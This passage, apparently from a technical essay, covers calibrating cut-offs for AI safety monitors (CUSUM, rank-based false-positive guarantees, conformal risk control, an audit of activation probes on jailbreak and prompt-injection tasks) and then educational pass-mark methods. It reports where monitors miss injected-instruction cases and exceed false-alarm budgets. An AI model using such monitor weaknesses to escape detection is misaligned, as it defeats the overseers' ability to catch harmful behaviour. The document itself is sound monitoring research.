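The allowance k is set to 0.5 here, between a typical harmless score and a typical harmful one. Harmless messages usually lower the total, but never below zero, so an attacker cannot use a long harmless opening to offset later harmful messages. Once harmful messages begin, the total tends to climb, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a cut-off. CUSUM cannot do better than the 46% because the point where the harmful messages begin has to be inferred from noisy scores.

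When the harmless and harmful distributions are known, CUSUM asymptotically attains the shortest detection delay possible at a given false-alarm rate, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes. That paper uses CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up within an answer. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports one attack prompt whose CUSUM total crossed its cut-off, while a baseline that averaged over fixed windows never crossed its own.

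*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUM to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. The full system caught 88.7% of attacks with 7.9% false positives. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% with 13.8% false positives. Removing CUSUM raised both rates, as lowering a cut-off would, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether CUSUM better separates attacks from harmless conversations.

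Yan and colleagues also set k to the average harmless score, so the total has no tendency to fall in harmless conversations. Since it can't go below zero, it will tend to drift upward as the conversation continues. This probably mattered little in their main dataset, where conversations average about five turns, but it could matter for an agent that works for hours. Even with a better k, random noise will eventually push the total over the cut-off if a harmless conversation lasts long enough.

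All of this makes it hard to work out a conversation's false-positive rate from the rate for each message. The developer should instead run the complete rule, including any maximum, window or reset, on harmless conversations and set the cut-off using the final scores. Those scores then reflect any dependence between messages. But the harmless conversations need about the same mix of lengths as live traffic, which Kramár and colleagues' short prompts did not have.

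The cut-off has to be set again whenever the rule changes. When Corll raised the weight on persistent matches from 0.375 to 0.400 and kept the cut-off at 0.7, detection rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. A conversation in which every message matched the same pattern of weight 0.3 scored 0.675 before the change and exactly 0.7 after it.

### How many harmless examples a cut-off needs

A cut-off that flags 1% of a sample of harmless conversations may flag more than 1% of other harmless conversations. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. They set each cut-off so that at most 5% of the harmless cases in the dataset exceeded it. The true false-positive rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the error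 over several splits of the data, did no better.

Their solution is to pick a somewhat higher cut-off and calculate how much higher it should be. The developer scores m harmless conversations that weren't used to train the monitor and sets the cut-off at the r-th highest score. Only scores strictly above the cut-off raise an alarm. The true false-positive rate, q, is the share of all harmless conversations that score above the cut-off. The developer can't observe q, but can work out how it varies from sample to sample.

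For each conversation in the sample, let u be the share of all harmless conversations that score higher. If scores never tie, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Higher scores have smaller u, so q is the r-th smallest of m independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Therefore q follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, and its average is r/(m + 1).

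The rate q exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r of the m conversations have a u below α. Each one does so with probability α, which gives

chance that q > α = sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(m, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations from m. For 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less. The safest choice is r = 1, which puts the cut-off at the highest harmless score in the sample. Only the first term of the sum then remains, so the requirement becomes (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or

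m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Least number of independent harmless units |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of units needed to certify a false-positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the limit on that rate. With fewer units, even a cut-off at the highest score in the sample can't be certified to stay within the limit.

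The minimum is enough for the guarantee but costs some detection, because the highest of 299 harmless scores is usually well above the ideal cut-off. More data lets the developer use a lower rank. In the invented service, with a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the typical (median) results are:

| Harmless conversations | Cut-off | True false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.23% | 57% |
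| 1,568 | 10th highest | 0.62% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 73% |
| Unlimited | Exactly 2.33 | 1% | 75% |

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the sample-size requirement applies only to the held-out harmless cases. The amount of training data affects how well the monitor detects harm, but not whether the false-positive limit holds. The same method can certify that a monitor misses at most 5% of attacks. For this, a developer needs at least 59 independent attacks and can set the cut-off just low enough to catch them all.

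The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, as long as only scores strictly above the cut-off raise an alarm, but ties can make it very conservative. If a language model grades suspicion from 0 to 10 and the chosen rank falls on a grade of 7, no conversation graded 7 raises an alarm, even if many of them are harmful.

Somebody also has to check that the calibration conversations are harmless. At five minutes each, reading 2,995 of them takes about 250 hours. A few missed harmful conversations barely affect the limit on false alarms, but they can raise the cut-off and so reduce detection.

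The conversations must also be independent, which is harder to achieve. Three thousand conversations from 50 users may carry much less information than 3,000 independent ones, because each user tends to ask about the same subjects. A developer could treat each user as a single sample instead, but 50 users are too few to certify even a 5% false-positive rate.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control needs less data because it promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose a setting for a model so that its expected loss on a new case stays below a limit. For a monitor, the loss can be 1 for a false alarm on a harmless conversation and 0 otherwise. If k of the n calibration conversations score above the cut-off, their rule requires

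(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

When a new harmless conversation is ranked by score together with the n calibration conversations, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the top k + 1, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + 1) if there are no ties.

With k = 0, the rule needs n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 conversations for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. But the limit holds only on average over the calibration samples a developer might draw. With 99 conversations and a 1% limit, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the developer's cut-off has a true false-positive rate above 1%. A larger sample brings the true rate closer to 1%, but the chance that it is slightly above 1% rises towards one half.

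| Method | What it guarantees for a 1% limit | Least data | Assumption about harmless units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 1% of the sample | Nothing; the true rate exceeds 1% about half the time | None | None |
| Conformal risk control | The rate averages at most 1% over possible samples | 99 | Exchangeable |
| Neyman–Pearson rank rule | The rate is at most 1% in 95% of possible samples | 299 | Independent, from one distribution |

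Units are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order, which is a weaker condition than independence. Conformal risk control also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the cut-off rises. False alarms satisfy this because raising the cut-off never adds one. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that sets hundreds of cut-offs, but a company that sets a single cut-off for a whole service has more reason to want 95% confidence in that cut-off.

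In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of guarantee to monitors that score a language model's output as it is being written. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score at any step crosses the cut-off, and they count a false alarm when this happens anywhere in a safe output. Because the alarm unit is the whole output, the guarantee already accounts for the chance of a false alarm at each step. For the stricter guarantee, they use a more general statistical bound instead of the Beta distribution.

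CUSUM was compared with the e-valuator, a method that learns how scores evolve in good and bad outputs and tracks how many times more likely the scores so far are in a bad output than in a good one. If the likelihoods are exact, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 on a good output, however long the output gets. CUSUM does not guarantee a false-alarm limit that holds at any length. In practice the e-valuator has to estimate the likelihoods, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit when the limit was set at 5% and at 10% and it monitored Mistral-7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems.

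The simple cut-off kept false alarms within the limit in these tests. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators caught more wrong answers but raised their alarms much later. The simple cut-off raised its alarms after about half of the output. An early alarm is valuable if the service can stop the answer.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, and detection depended on the quality of the score. The detection rate was close to 100% on a dataset for which researchers had specifically trained the scoring model, but stayed below 80% on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced a dedicated scoring model with the language model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. A developer can instead calibrate the cut-off to limit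 missed detections, but the false-alarm rate then has no guaranteed limit.

Both guarantees assume that future conversations resemble the calibration conversations. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into the conversation, and companies update their models. Using whole conversations or users as units accounts for dependence within each unit, but not for changes in traffic over time.

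### An audit of four monitors

Gao tested how well activation probes survive these requirements. The audit covers four tasks, each with its own alarm unit:

- Models Under Pressure asks whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation. The unit is one message.
- LASR asks whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, is about to refuse a request. The unit is one request.
- AgentDojo asks whether an AI agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out. The unit is a security case, which the agent attempts ten times.
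- ST-WebAgentBench asks whether an agent that operates business software in a web browser will fail its task. The unit is a task template, with several attempts.

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that reads the visible text, a probe that reads activations, and a joint monitor that combines them. In three tasks, the text monitor also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

Gao used the rank rule on separate calibration units to set cut-offs for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, at 95% confidence. When a unit contained several harmless attempts, Gao used the highest score among them as the unit's score. Gao froze the cut-offs before applying them to the test data. If no rank could meet the budget, the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao recorded this as an abstention rather than a perfect false-positive rate.

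The joint monitors gave these results:

| Task | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms, detection | 10% budget: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No cut-off | No cut-off |

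Gao had required 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. But the 64% in the first row is better than it looks, because the monitor flagged just 0.7% of harmless test messages, well under its 5% budget. Gao had only 69 harmless calibration messages, so the cut-off for that budget had to be the highest score among them. With more calibration data, Gao might have been able to use much of the remaining budget to detect more. LASR had 372 units and came closer to using its budget, so its shortfall reflects more overlap between the scores of the two groups.

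Activations did improve detection in these two tasks. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor caught 64% of high-stakes messages, compared with 38% for the text monitor, and 72% of refusals, compared with 61%. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the joint monitor still did better on the 762 that did not.

The most striking failure was on AgentDojo. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. At the 10% budget it caught four. Part of this gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC on single attempts but the detection rate on cases. The main AgentDojo monitors had AUROCs of about 0.8 when measured on cases, and they caught one or two of the 38 at the 5% budget.

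False alarms also exceeded the budget. With the budget set at 10%, the main activation probe flagged 18.7% of harmless attempts (14 of 75), and the text and joint monitors each flagged 20%. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the probe's only 0.17% of the time. The calibration and test cases must have differed in some way that mattered, and a larger calibration set of the same kind would not have fixed this.

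The AgentDojo results also depended on how many attempts made up a case. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, the joint monitor caught 14% of unsafe cases at the 5% budget and 64% at the 10% budget. The false-alarm rate at the 10% budget was 12% rather than 20%. The catch rates are based on only 14 unsafe cases. An average over all cases can also hide differences in false-alarm rates between types of task. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% budget came from tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where they amounted to 14% of harmless cases, compared with 2.7% overall.

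In ST-WebAgentBench, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but 23 calibration units were too few to certify a 10% limit on the false-positive rate with 95% confidence. That requires 29 units, and the lowest limit that 23 can certify is 12.2%. With a 5% budget, conformal risk control would have allowed a cut-off at the highest of the 23 scores, with a 31% chance that the true false-positive rate was above 5%.

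Gao also trained a LASR probe specifically for false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence against choosing monitors by AUROC, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

The audit is too small to establish how often activation probes fail in practice. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe test cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The probe caught none of them, which makes a true detection rate above 8% unlikely if the cases are independent, but only for that probe and that kind of attack. Only the AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests were planned in advance, and both used one layer of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The other two tests were retrospective and used benchmarks whose earlier results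 Gao had inspected. None of the tests included attackers who adapt to the monitor or measured the consequences of false alarms.

Budgets of 5% and 10% are also loose for a large service. Only LASR had enough harmless calibration units to certify any cut-off at a 1% limit, and none of the four had enough at 0.1%.

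## How testing bodies set pass marks

With enough harmless data, a developer can certify that a monitor's false-positive rate stays below 1%, but somebody still has to decide whether 1% is the right limit. Examination boards face a similar decision. A licensing exam gives each candidate a score, and the board has to decide which scores are high enough for a license. The scores usually have no gap in them that would show where competence begins. A Council of Europe text on language testing describes the task as compressing a broad range of scores into a few ranked categories.

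Testing bodies call this standard setting. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a training module for the US National Council on Measurement in Education, uses the measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a pass mark. The performance standard describes the lowest level of performance that is good enough for some purpose, and the pass mark is the point on the score scale used to apply that description. Choosing that point takes human judgement, which some critics consider arbitrary. The methods below organise that judgement in different ways.

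### From a description to a number

Most of the work of setting a pass mark comes before anyone proposes a number. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie, 2006), written for the test developer ETS, describes a process in which policymakers first decide what the pass mark is for and name the levels of performance, such as basic, proficient and advanced. Teachers then describe what a student at each level can do. In one American reading assessment, basic fourth-graders can make simple inferences from a text, while proficient ones can also draw conclusions from it. A testing program with three levels in each of six grades and two subjects needs 36 such descriptions.

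The organisers then choose judges who know the subject and the candidates. Zieky and Perie cite research suggesting 10 to 15 judges per panel. The example above would need 12 two-day meetings, one for each grade and subject, so having 13 judges at each would take 312 days of judges' time.

Before rating anything, the judges agree on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone on the line between deserving to fail and deserving to pass. They consider a borderline candidate rather than an average one because the pass mark only has to separate people near that line. Leo Nedelsky, who published one of the earliest methods in 1954, called the borderline candidate the "F-D student", after the American grades on either side of the pass mark.

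Judging usually takes two or more rounds, and the judges work without data in the first. The organisers then show them how their ratings compare, how hard real candidates found each question, and often what share would fail under the panel's current pass mark. The judges discuss this and rate again. Some specialists object that data on real candidates distort a judgement about what people ought to know. Zieky and Perie answer that judges always rely on some idea of what people can do, since nobody would require schoolchildren to run a mile in three minutes. They add that accurate data are better than each judge's impression.

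Fitzpatrick's 1989 review, as summarised by Cizek, found that discussion tends to push a group of judges further in the direction it already leaned. Having judges record their ratings privately reduces this effect.

The panel only recommends a pass mark. A body with legal or political authority, such as a state board of education, can accept, change or reject it. That body may decide, for example, that passing a doubtful student is better than failing one, though a body that licenses airline pilots would probably decide the opposite.

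### Angoff's method

The most widely used method based on test questions comes from a 1971 book chapter by William Angoff, which ETS reissued as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (Angoff, 1984). Angoff suggested that judges decide whether a "minimally acceptable person" would answer each question correctly. In a footnote, he mentioned a variation, now called the Angoff method, in which judges estimate the probability of a correct answer. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right.

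Suppose five judges rate a five-question test:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Question 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Question 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Question 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
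| Total | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 3.30 | 3.20 |

A candidate with a 0.88 chance on a question earns 0.88 marks on it on average, so each judge's total is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate. The pass mark is the average of these totals, which is 3.20. Cizek advises rounding up, since only a candidate with 4 correct answers has reached 3.20. Judges B and D would each have required only 3 correct answers.

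The judges' totals have a standard deviation, s, of 0.34. If the five judges were a random sample of all suitable judges and worked independently, the standard error of the pass mark would be

standard error = s / √(number of judges) = 0.34 / √5 = 0.15

The standard error is roughly how far the pass mark would typically move if the board repeated the exercise with five other judges. On a 100-question exam where the judges differed in the same way throughout, the pass mark would be 64, with a standard deviation of 6.8 between judges and a standard error of 3.0. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve with mean 70 and standard deviation 10, a pass mark of 64 fails 27% of them. A pass mark one standard error lower fails 18%, and a pass mark one standard error higher fails 38%.

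Reports don't all use "standard error" in the same way. Ricker's review of the method equates it with the standard deviation of the judges' totals, which would be 6.8 in this example. That figure measures how far a single judge's total tends to be from the average, while 3.0 measures the uncertainty in the average.

It is also easy to trust the formula too much, because panels are seldom random samples and judges who have talked to each other are no longer independent. Cizek reproduces two rounds of ratings by 13 judges on 10 questions. Between rounds, the standard deviation of the judges' averages fell from 6.90 to 4.65 percentage points, which reduces the calculated standard error from 1.9 to 1.3. The pass mark rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. The judges may have understood the task better by the second round, but Cizek notes that one dominant person could produce the same convergence.

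A different set of questions could change the pass mark too. Brennan and Lockwood's *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (1980) uses generalizability theory, which divides the variation in a measurement among its sources, to estimate how much pass marks from the two methods can be expected to vary.

Angoff's original yes-or-no version has returned because judges find it easier. However, it can go badly wrong, because judges are in effect deciding whether a borderline candidate has a better than even chance of answering each question correctly. If borderline candidates had a 70% chance on every question of a 100-question test, judges who estimated the probabilities accurately would set a pass mark of 70, but judges who gave accurate yes-or-no answers would say yes to every question and set it at 100. Turning each estimate into a yes or no before adding them up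 loses information in the same way as applying a cut-off to each message before combining the scores.

### Other ways of rating questions

In Nedelsky's method, which works only for multiple-choice questions, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. The method assumes that the candidate guesses at random among the rest, so with two of five answers crossed out, the chance of a correct answer is one in three. The pass mark is the sum of these chances across all questions, as in Angoff's method. No question can have a chance between 50% and 100%, because the candidate either knows the right answer or guesses among at least two. Judges rarely cross out every wrong answer, which may be why the method often gives lower pass marks than others.

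Ebel's method accounts for a question's importance as well as its difficulty. Judges sort the questions into 12 groups, from essential and easy to questionable and hard, and estimate the percentage of each group that a borderline candidate would get right. The pass mark is the average of these percentages, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Cizek remarks that the method can expose poor test construction, since an exam shouldn't contain questions whose relevance is questionable.

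In Jaeger's method, judges decide whether every candidate should be able to answer each question. Each group with a legitimate interest in the exam has its own panel, and the recommended pass mark is the lowest of the panels' medians. Cizek notes that choosing the lowest involves an unstated belief about which error is worse. The choice favours candidates who might wrongly fail over people who might suffer if an incompetent candidate passed.

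### The Bookmark method

Estimating dozens of probabilities is tiring, and judges may not do it well. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) describes the Bookmark method, which dates from 1996 and is meant to simplify the task. The organisers print the questions in order of difficulty, one to a page. Each judge starts with the easiest question and places a marker where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below a stated response probability, usually 67%.

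Turning a marker into a pass mark requires item response theory, a family of models that place the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Setting P to 0.67 gives θ = b + 0.71, which is the borderline candidate's ability implied by a marker at a question of difficulty b. The pass mark is the score that the model predicts for a candidate whose θ is the average of the judges' values.

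Cizek and colleagues work through a British reading test for 11-year-olds, with 37 questions worth 50 points. Their model is slightly more complex because questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak candidates. Of 12 judges, seven chose the question on page 6 of the booklet, three chose page 5 and two chose page 2. Cizek and colleagues convert an average ability of −1.594 to an expected score of 15.25 points, although the 12 ability values they list average −1.65. The pass mark is far higher than the page number 6 because a pupil with a 67% chance of getting the question on that page right will also get some of the harder questions right.

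If the markers stay in the same places, the pass mark depends heavily on the choice of 67%. With a response probability of 50%, the same 12 markers would give an average ability of −2.32, and the expected score on the 27 multiple-choice questions alone would fall from about 10 to about 7. In theory, judges working with 50% would place their markers later in the booklet and arrive at the same pass mark. Cizek and colleagues leave it to future research whether judges can apply one response probability more accurately than another.

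### Judging people instead of questions

Teachers and supervisors are used to judging whether someone is competent, and two methods make use of this. In the borderline group method, judges name real candidates whose skills they consider borderline, and the pass mark is the group's median score. The median is better than the mean because a candidate with an extreme score probably did not belong in the group. If the group's scores are widely spread, the judges may have included people they did not know well or disagreed about what "borderline" means.

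In the contrasting groups method, judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The organisers calculate the share of qualified candidates at each score and smooth out random bumps, for example by averaging neighbouring scores. The pass mark is the score at which this share reaches a chosen level. Zieky and Perie's account, which comes from an earlier ETS manual, *Passing Scores* (Livingston and Zieky, 1982), bases the level on how bad it is to pass an unqualified candidate compared with failing a qualified one. If the two errors are equally bad, the level is 50%. The level rises to 67% if passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad, and to 75% if it is three times as bad.

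Suppose judges classify 200 candidates, 120 as qualified and 80 as unqualified. The last two columns show what would happen if the pass mark were the lowest score in the row:

| Score | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified | Qualified candidates who pass | Unqualified candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–59 | 9 | 27 | 25% | 98% | 78% |
| 60–69 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 91% | 44% |
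| 70–79 | 48 | 12 | 80% | 66% | 19% |
| 80–89 | 31 | 3 | 91% | 26% | 4% |

If both errors are equally bad, the pass mark is 60, the start of the lowest band in which most candidates are qualified. This mark fails 11 qualified candidates and passes 35 unqualified ones. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the pass mark rises to 70, because the 60% share of qualified candidates in the band starting at 60 is no longer enough.

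The last two columns also give the points of an ROC curve. The share of qualified candidates who pass is the detection rate of a test for competence, and the share of unqualified candidates who pass is its false-positive rate. Lowering the pass mark from 70 to 60 raises both by 25 percentage points, so the slope of the curve between those points is 1. Under the lowest-cost rule, lowering the pass mark is worthwhile if the slope is greater than the ratio of unqualified to qualified candidates, multiplied by the cost of passing an unqualified candidate relative to failing a qualified one. If the two costs are equal, this threshold is 80/120, or 0.67, and the pass mark should fall to 60. If passing an unqualified candidate is twice as bad, the threshold is 1.33, and the pass mark should stay at 70. These are the same answers as before. Youden's index has the same value at 60 and at 70, so it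 doesn't favor either mark.

The contrasting groups method is the choice of a point on an ROC curve, with expert judgement taken as the truth, so mistakes in that judgement can shift the pass mark. Suppose that at every score the judges misclassify 10% of qualified and 10% of unqualified candidates. At the score where half the candidates are qualified, the judges still label half of them qualified, so a pass mark set there doesn't move. But at the score where the judges label 75% qualified, 81% actually are. A board that wanted the score at which 75% of candidates are qualified would set its pass mark too high.

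Systematic mistakes can do more damage. Zieky and Perie warn that teachers judging writing skills may be influenced by handwriting or by whether students hand in work on time. They still recommend the method whenever trustworthy judgements are available, because it is the only one that lets a board estimate how often each kind of error will occur. They suggest at least 100 classified candidates in each group.

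The sample doesn't have to match the population's distribution of scores. An organiser can choose ten candidates from every five-point range, so that there are enough near the likely pass mark. The share of qualified candidates at each score will still be correct as long as those chosen are typical of everyone with that score, but the organiser has to reweight the two columns for the ROC curve to match the real distribution.

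In the Body of Work method, used for essays and other written work, judges read everything a student wrote in the test and assign it to a level without knowing the score. In the first round, they classify work from across the score range, which shows roughly where their classifications change from one level to the next. In the second round, they classify more work from around those scores, and a logistic regression finds the score at which the higher level becomes more likely than not. In an example by Cizek and colleagues, 20 judges made 360 ratings of 40 students' work in the first round, which placed the three cut-offs at about 20, 29 and 39 points out of 50.

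### Limits on the failure rate

Judges who look only at the questions can recommend a pass mark that fails nearly everyone. In compromise methods, judges also state how many failures they would tolerate, which guards against this.

In Hofstee's method, each judge gives the lowest pass mark they would accept even if everybody failed, the highest they would accept even if everybody passed, and the lowest and highest failure rates they would accept. Suppose the judges' answers average 55 and 70 for the pass marks and 5% and 30% for the failure rates. On a graph of pass mark against failure rate, the organiser draws a straight line from a pass mark of 70 with 5% failing to a pass mark of 55 with 30% failing. The organiser then plots a curve showing the share of real candidates who would fail at each pass mark. The compromise pass mark is where the curve crosses the line.

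For the 100-question exam with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, they cross at a pass mark of 61.4, which fails 19% of candidates. Angoff's method gave 64, which fails 27%. Sometimes they don't cross. If the candidates had averaged 50, even the lowest acceptable pass mark would have failed 69% of them, and the judges would have had to reconsider their limits.

In Beuk's method, each judge gives only two numbers, the percentage of marks a candidate should need to pass and the percentage of candidates the judge expects to pass. Suppose the averages for the same exam are 64% of the marks, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, and 85% of candidates, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Only 73% of candidates actually score 64% or more, so the board can't have both. The method adjusts each number in proportion to how much the judges disagreed about it. The standard deviation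 for the pass mark is twice that for the pass rate, so the pass mark moves two points for every point the pass rate moves. The adjusted numbers match the candidates' actual scores at a pass mark of 60.4%, which 83% of candidates reach.

### Candidates close to the pass mark

A perfectly chosen pass mark would still misclassify some people, because the same person gets a somewhat different score on another day or with other questions. The standard error of measurement describes the size of this variation:

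standard error of measurement = (standard deviation of scores) × √(1 − reliability)

If a 100-question exam has a reliability of 0.90 and its scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.10, or 3.2 marks. A candidate's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent versions of the exam. With a pass mark of 64 and errors that follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true score is 66 fails 26% of the time, and one whose true score is 60 passes 10% of the time.

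Measurement error is about as large as the pass mark's standard error of 3.0, but it pushes some candidates' scores up and others down, so it largely cancels out in the overall failure rate. An error in the pass mark affects every candidate in the same direction, and testing more candidates doesn't reduce it.

A board can lower the pass mark to protect competent candidates from bad luck. Lowering it by one standard error of measurement, to 60.8, raises the chance of passing from 50% to 84% for a candidate whose true score is 64, and from 3% to 18% for one whose true score is 58.

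Decision consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of an exam. If scores on the two versions follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.90, a pass mark of 64 gives 88% of candidates the same result both times. With a correlation of 0.80, the share is 83%.

The consistency that chance alone would produce depends on the pass rate, so it is not always the 50% that Zieky and Perie equate with tossing a coin. If two unrelated exams each failed 27% of candidates, they would agree on 60% of them, because most people would pass both. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. For a consistency of 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.70. If only 5% of candidates failed, unrelated exams would agree on more than 90% of them, so a consistency of 90% would be no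 better than chance.

Even high consistency doesn't show that a pass mark is right. A pass mark of zero would be perfectly consistent.

### What boards have to document

Three American associations, representing education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Cizek and colleagues quote the rules on pass marks from the 1999 edition, and the 2014 edition keeps similar ones. Testing bodies should document:

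- why they use a pass mark and how they set it
- how they chose and trained the judges, and what qualifications the judges had
- whether the judges worked independently, and how far they agreed
- the standard error of measurement near each pass mark
- the percentage of candidates who would get the same result if they took the test again

Where feasible, a board should also base the pass mark on data about how test scores relate to relevant outcomes.

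Another rule in the 1999 edition is hard to reconcile with the compromise methods. Under this rule, the pass mark for a licence should depend on the knowledge and skills the job requires, and a board should not adjust it to control how many people pass. A board can still use tolerable failure rates to check whether its judges were unrealistic. But if it lowered the pass mark from 64 to 61.4 only because 27% seemed like too many failures, the change would be hard to defend.

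Zieky and Perie advise boards to keep records complete enough for someone to reconstruct and defend the whole process long after everyone involved has forgotten it. The records should include the judges' ratings from every round and the reasons for any change by policymakers. The Center for Assessment's *TAC Requirements for Standard Setting Reports* (2010) also calls for the number of judges who set each pass mark. In its example, a panel of 12 sets one pass mark together and then splits into two groups of six to set two more. If the judges disagree equally about all three, the standard errors of the last two are 41% larger than that of the first. A reader who knew only that the panel had 12 members would miss this difference.

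## How far judged pass marks can be trusted, and what monitors can borrow

Even with complete records of how a board set its pass mark, we can't tell whether another panel, or the same panel using another method, would have chosen roughly the same number. Specialists in educational testing have argued about this since the 1970s, and the same question applies when their methods are used to set a monitor's cut-off.

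### The charge that pass marks are arbitrary

The statistician Gene Glass started the dispute with *Standards and Criteria* (1976), a monograph that became a journal article in 1978. It examined six ways of setting a pass mark and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or built on arbitrary premises. Experts had told Glass that they always required a fixed share of correct answers, such as two-thirds, 70% or 90%, without asking how hard the questions would be. Seventh-graders in New Jersey averaged 86% on vertical addition and 46% on horizontal addition, so a rule of "80% correct" would be much harder to meet when the sums were laid out horizontally.

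Glass also rejected the idea of a minimally competent person, which most of the judging methods depend on. Skill runs continuously from none to excellent, and he doubted that anyone could name the slowest typing speed at which a secretary can still hold a job. He compared the idea to the "minimal lethal dose", which toxicologists had given up in the 1920s because no dose kills every animal while a slightly smaller one spares them all. They replaced it with the dose that kills half the animals. The choice of half is also a convention, but different laboratories can measure that dose and compare results.

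He thought minimizing the cost of errors doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to judge how bad each error is. He called the resulting decisions "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". The same objection applies to the lowest-cost rule for monitors, although people can at least dispute a cost ratio that is written down.

According to Shepard (1980) in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, the most common reply to the charge that pass marks are arbitrary came from James Popham. "Arbitrary" can mean either dependent on judgement or thoughtless, and a pass mark can depend on judgement without being thoughtless. Others replied that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only if someone would make pass-fail decisions anyway and the benefits outweigh the misclassifications. A service that can block a model's responses meets the first condition,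 since running it without a cut-off amounts to deciding to block nothing.

Glass preferred to ask whether performance was rising or falling, but admitted that someone would still have to decide how large a fall was tolerable. Shepard agrees that evaluating a school programme doesn't require a pass mark, though decisions about individuals may require one. Likewise, monitors need a cut-off to decide how to handle a conversation, but not to compare models.

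According to Cizek, the argument died down without a consensus, but more and more specialists gave up the idea that a true pass mark exists for judges to estimate. If they are right, a small standard error means only that similar judges would agree.

### Kane's two assumptions

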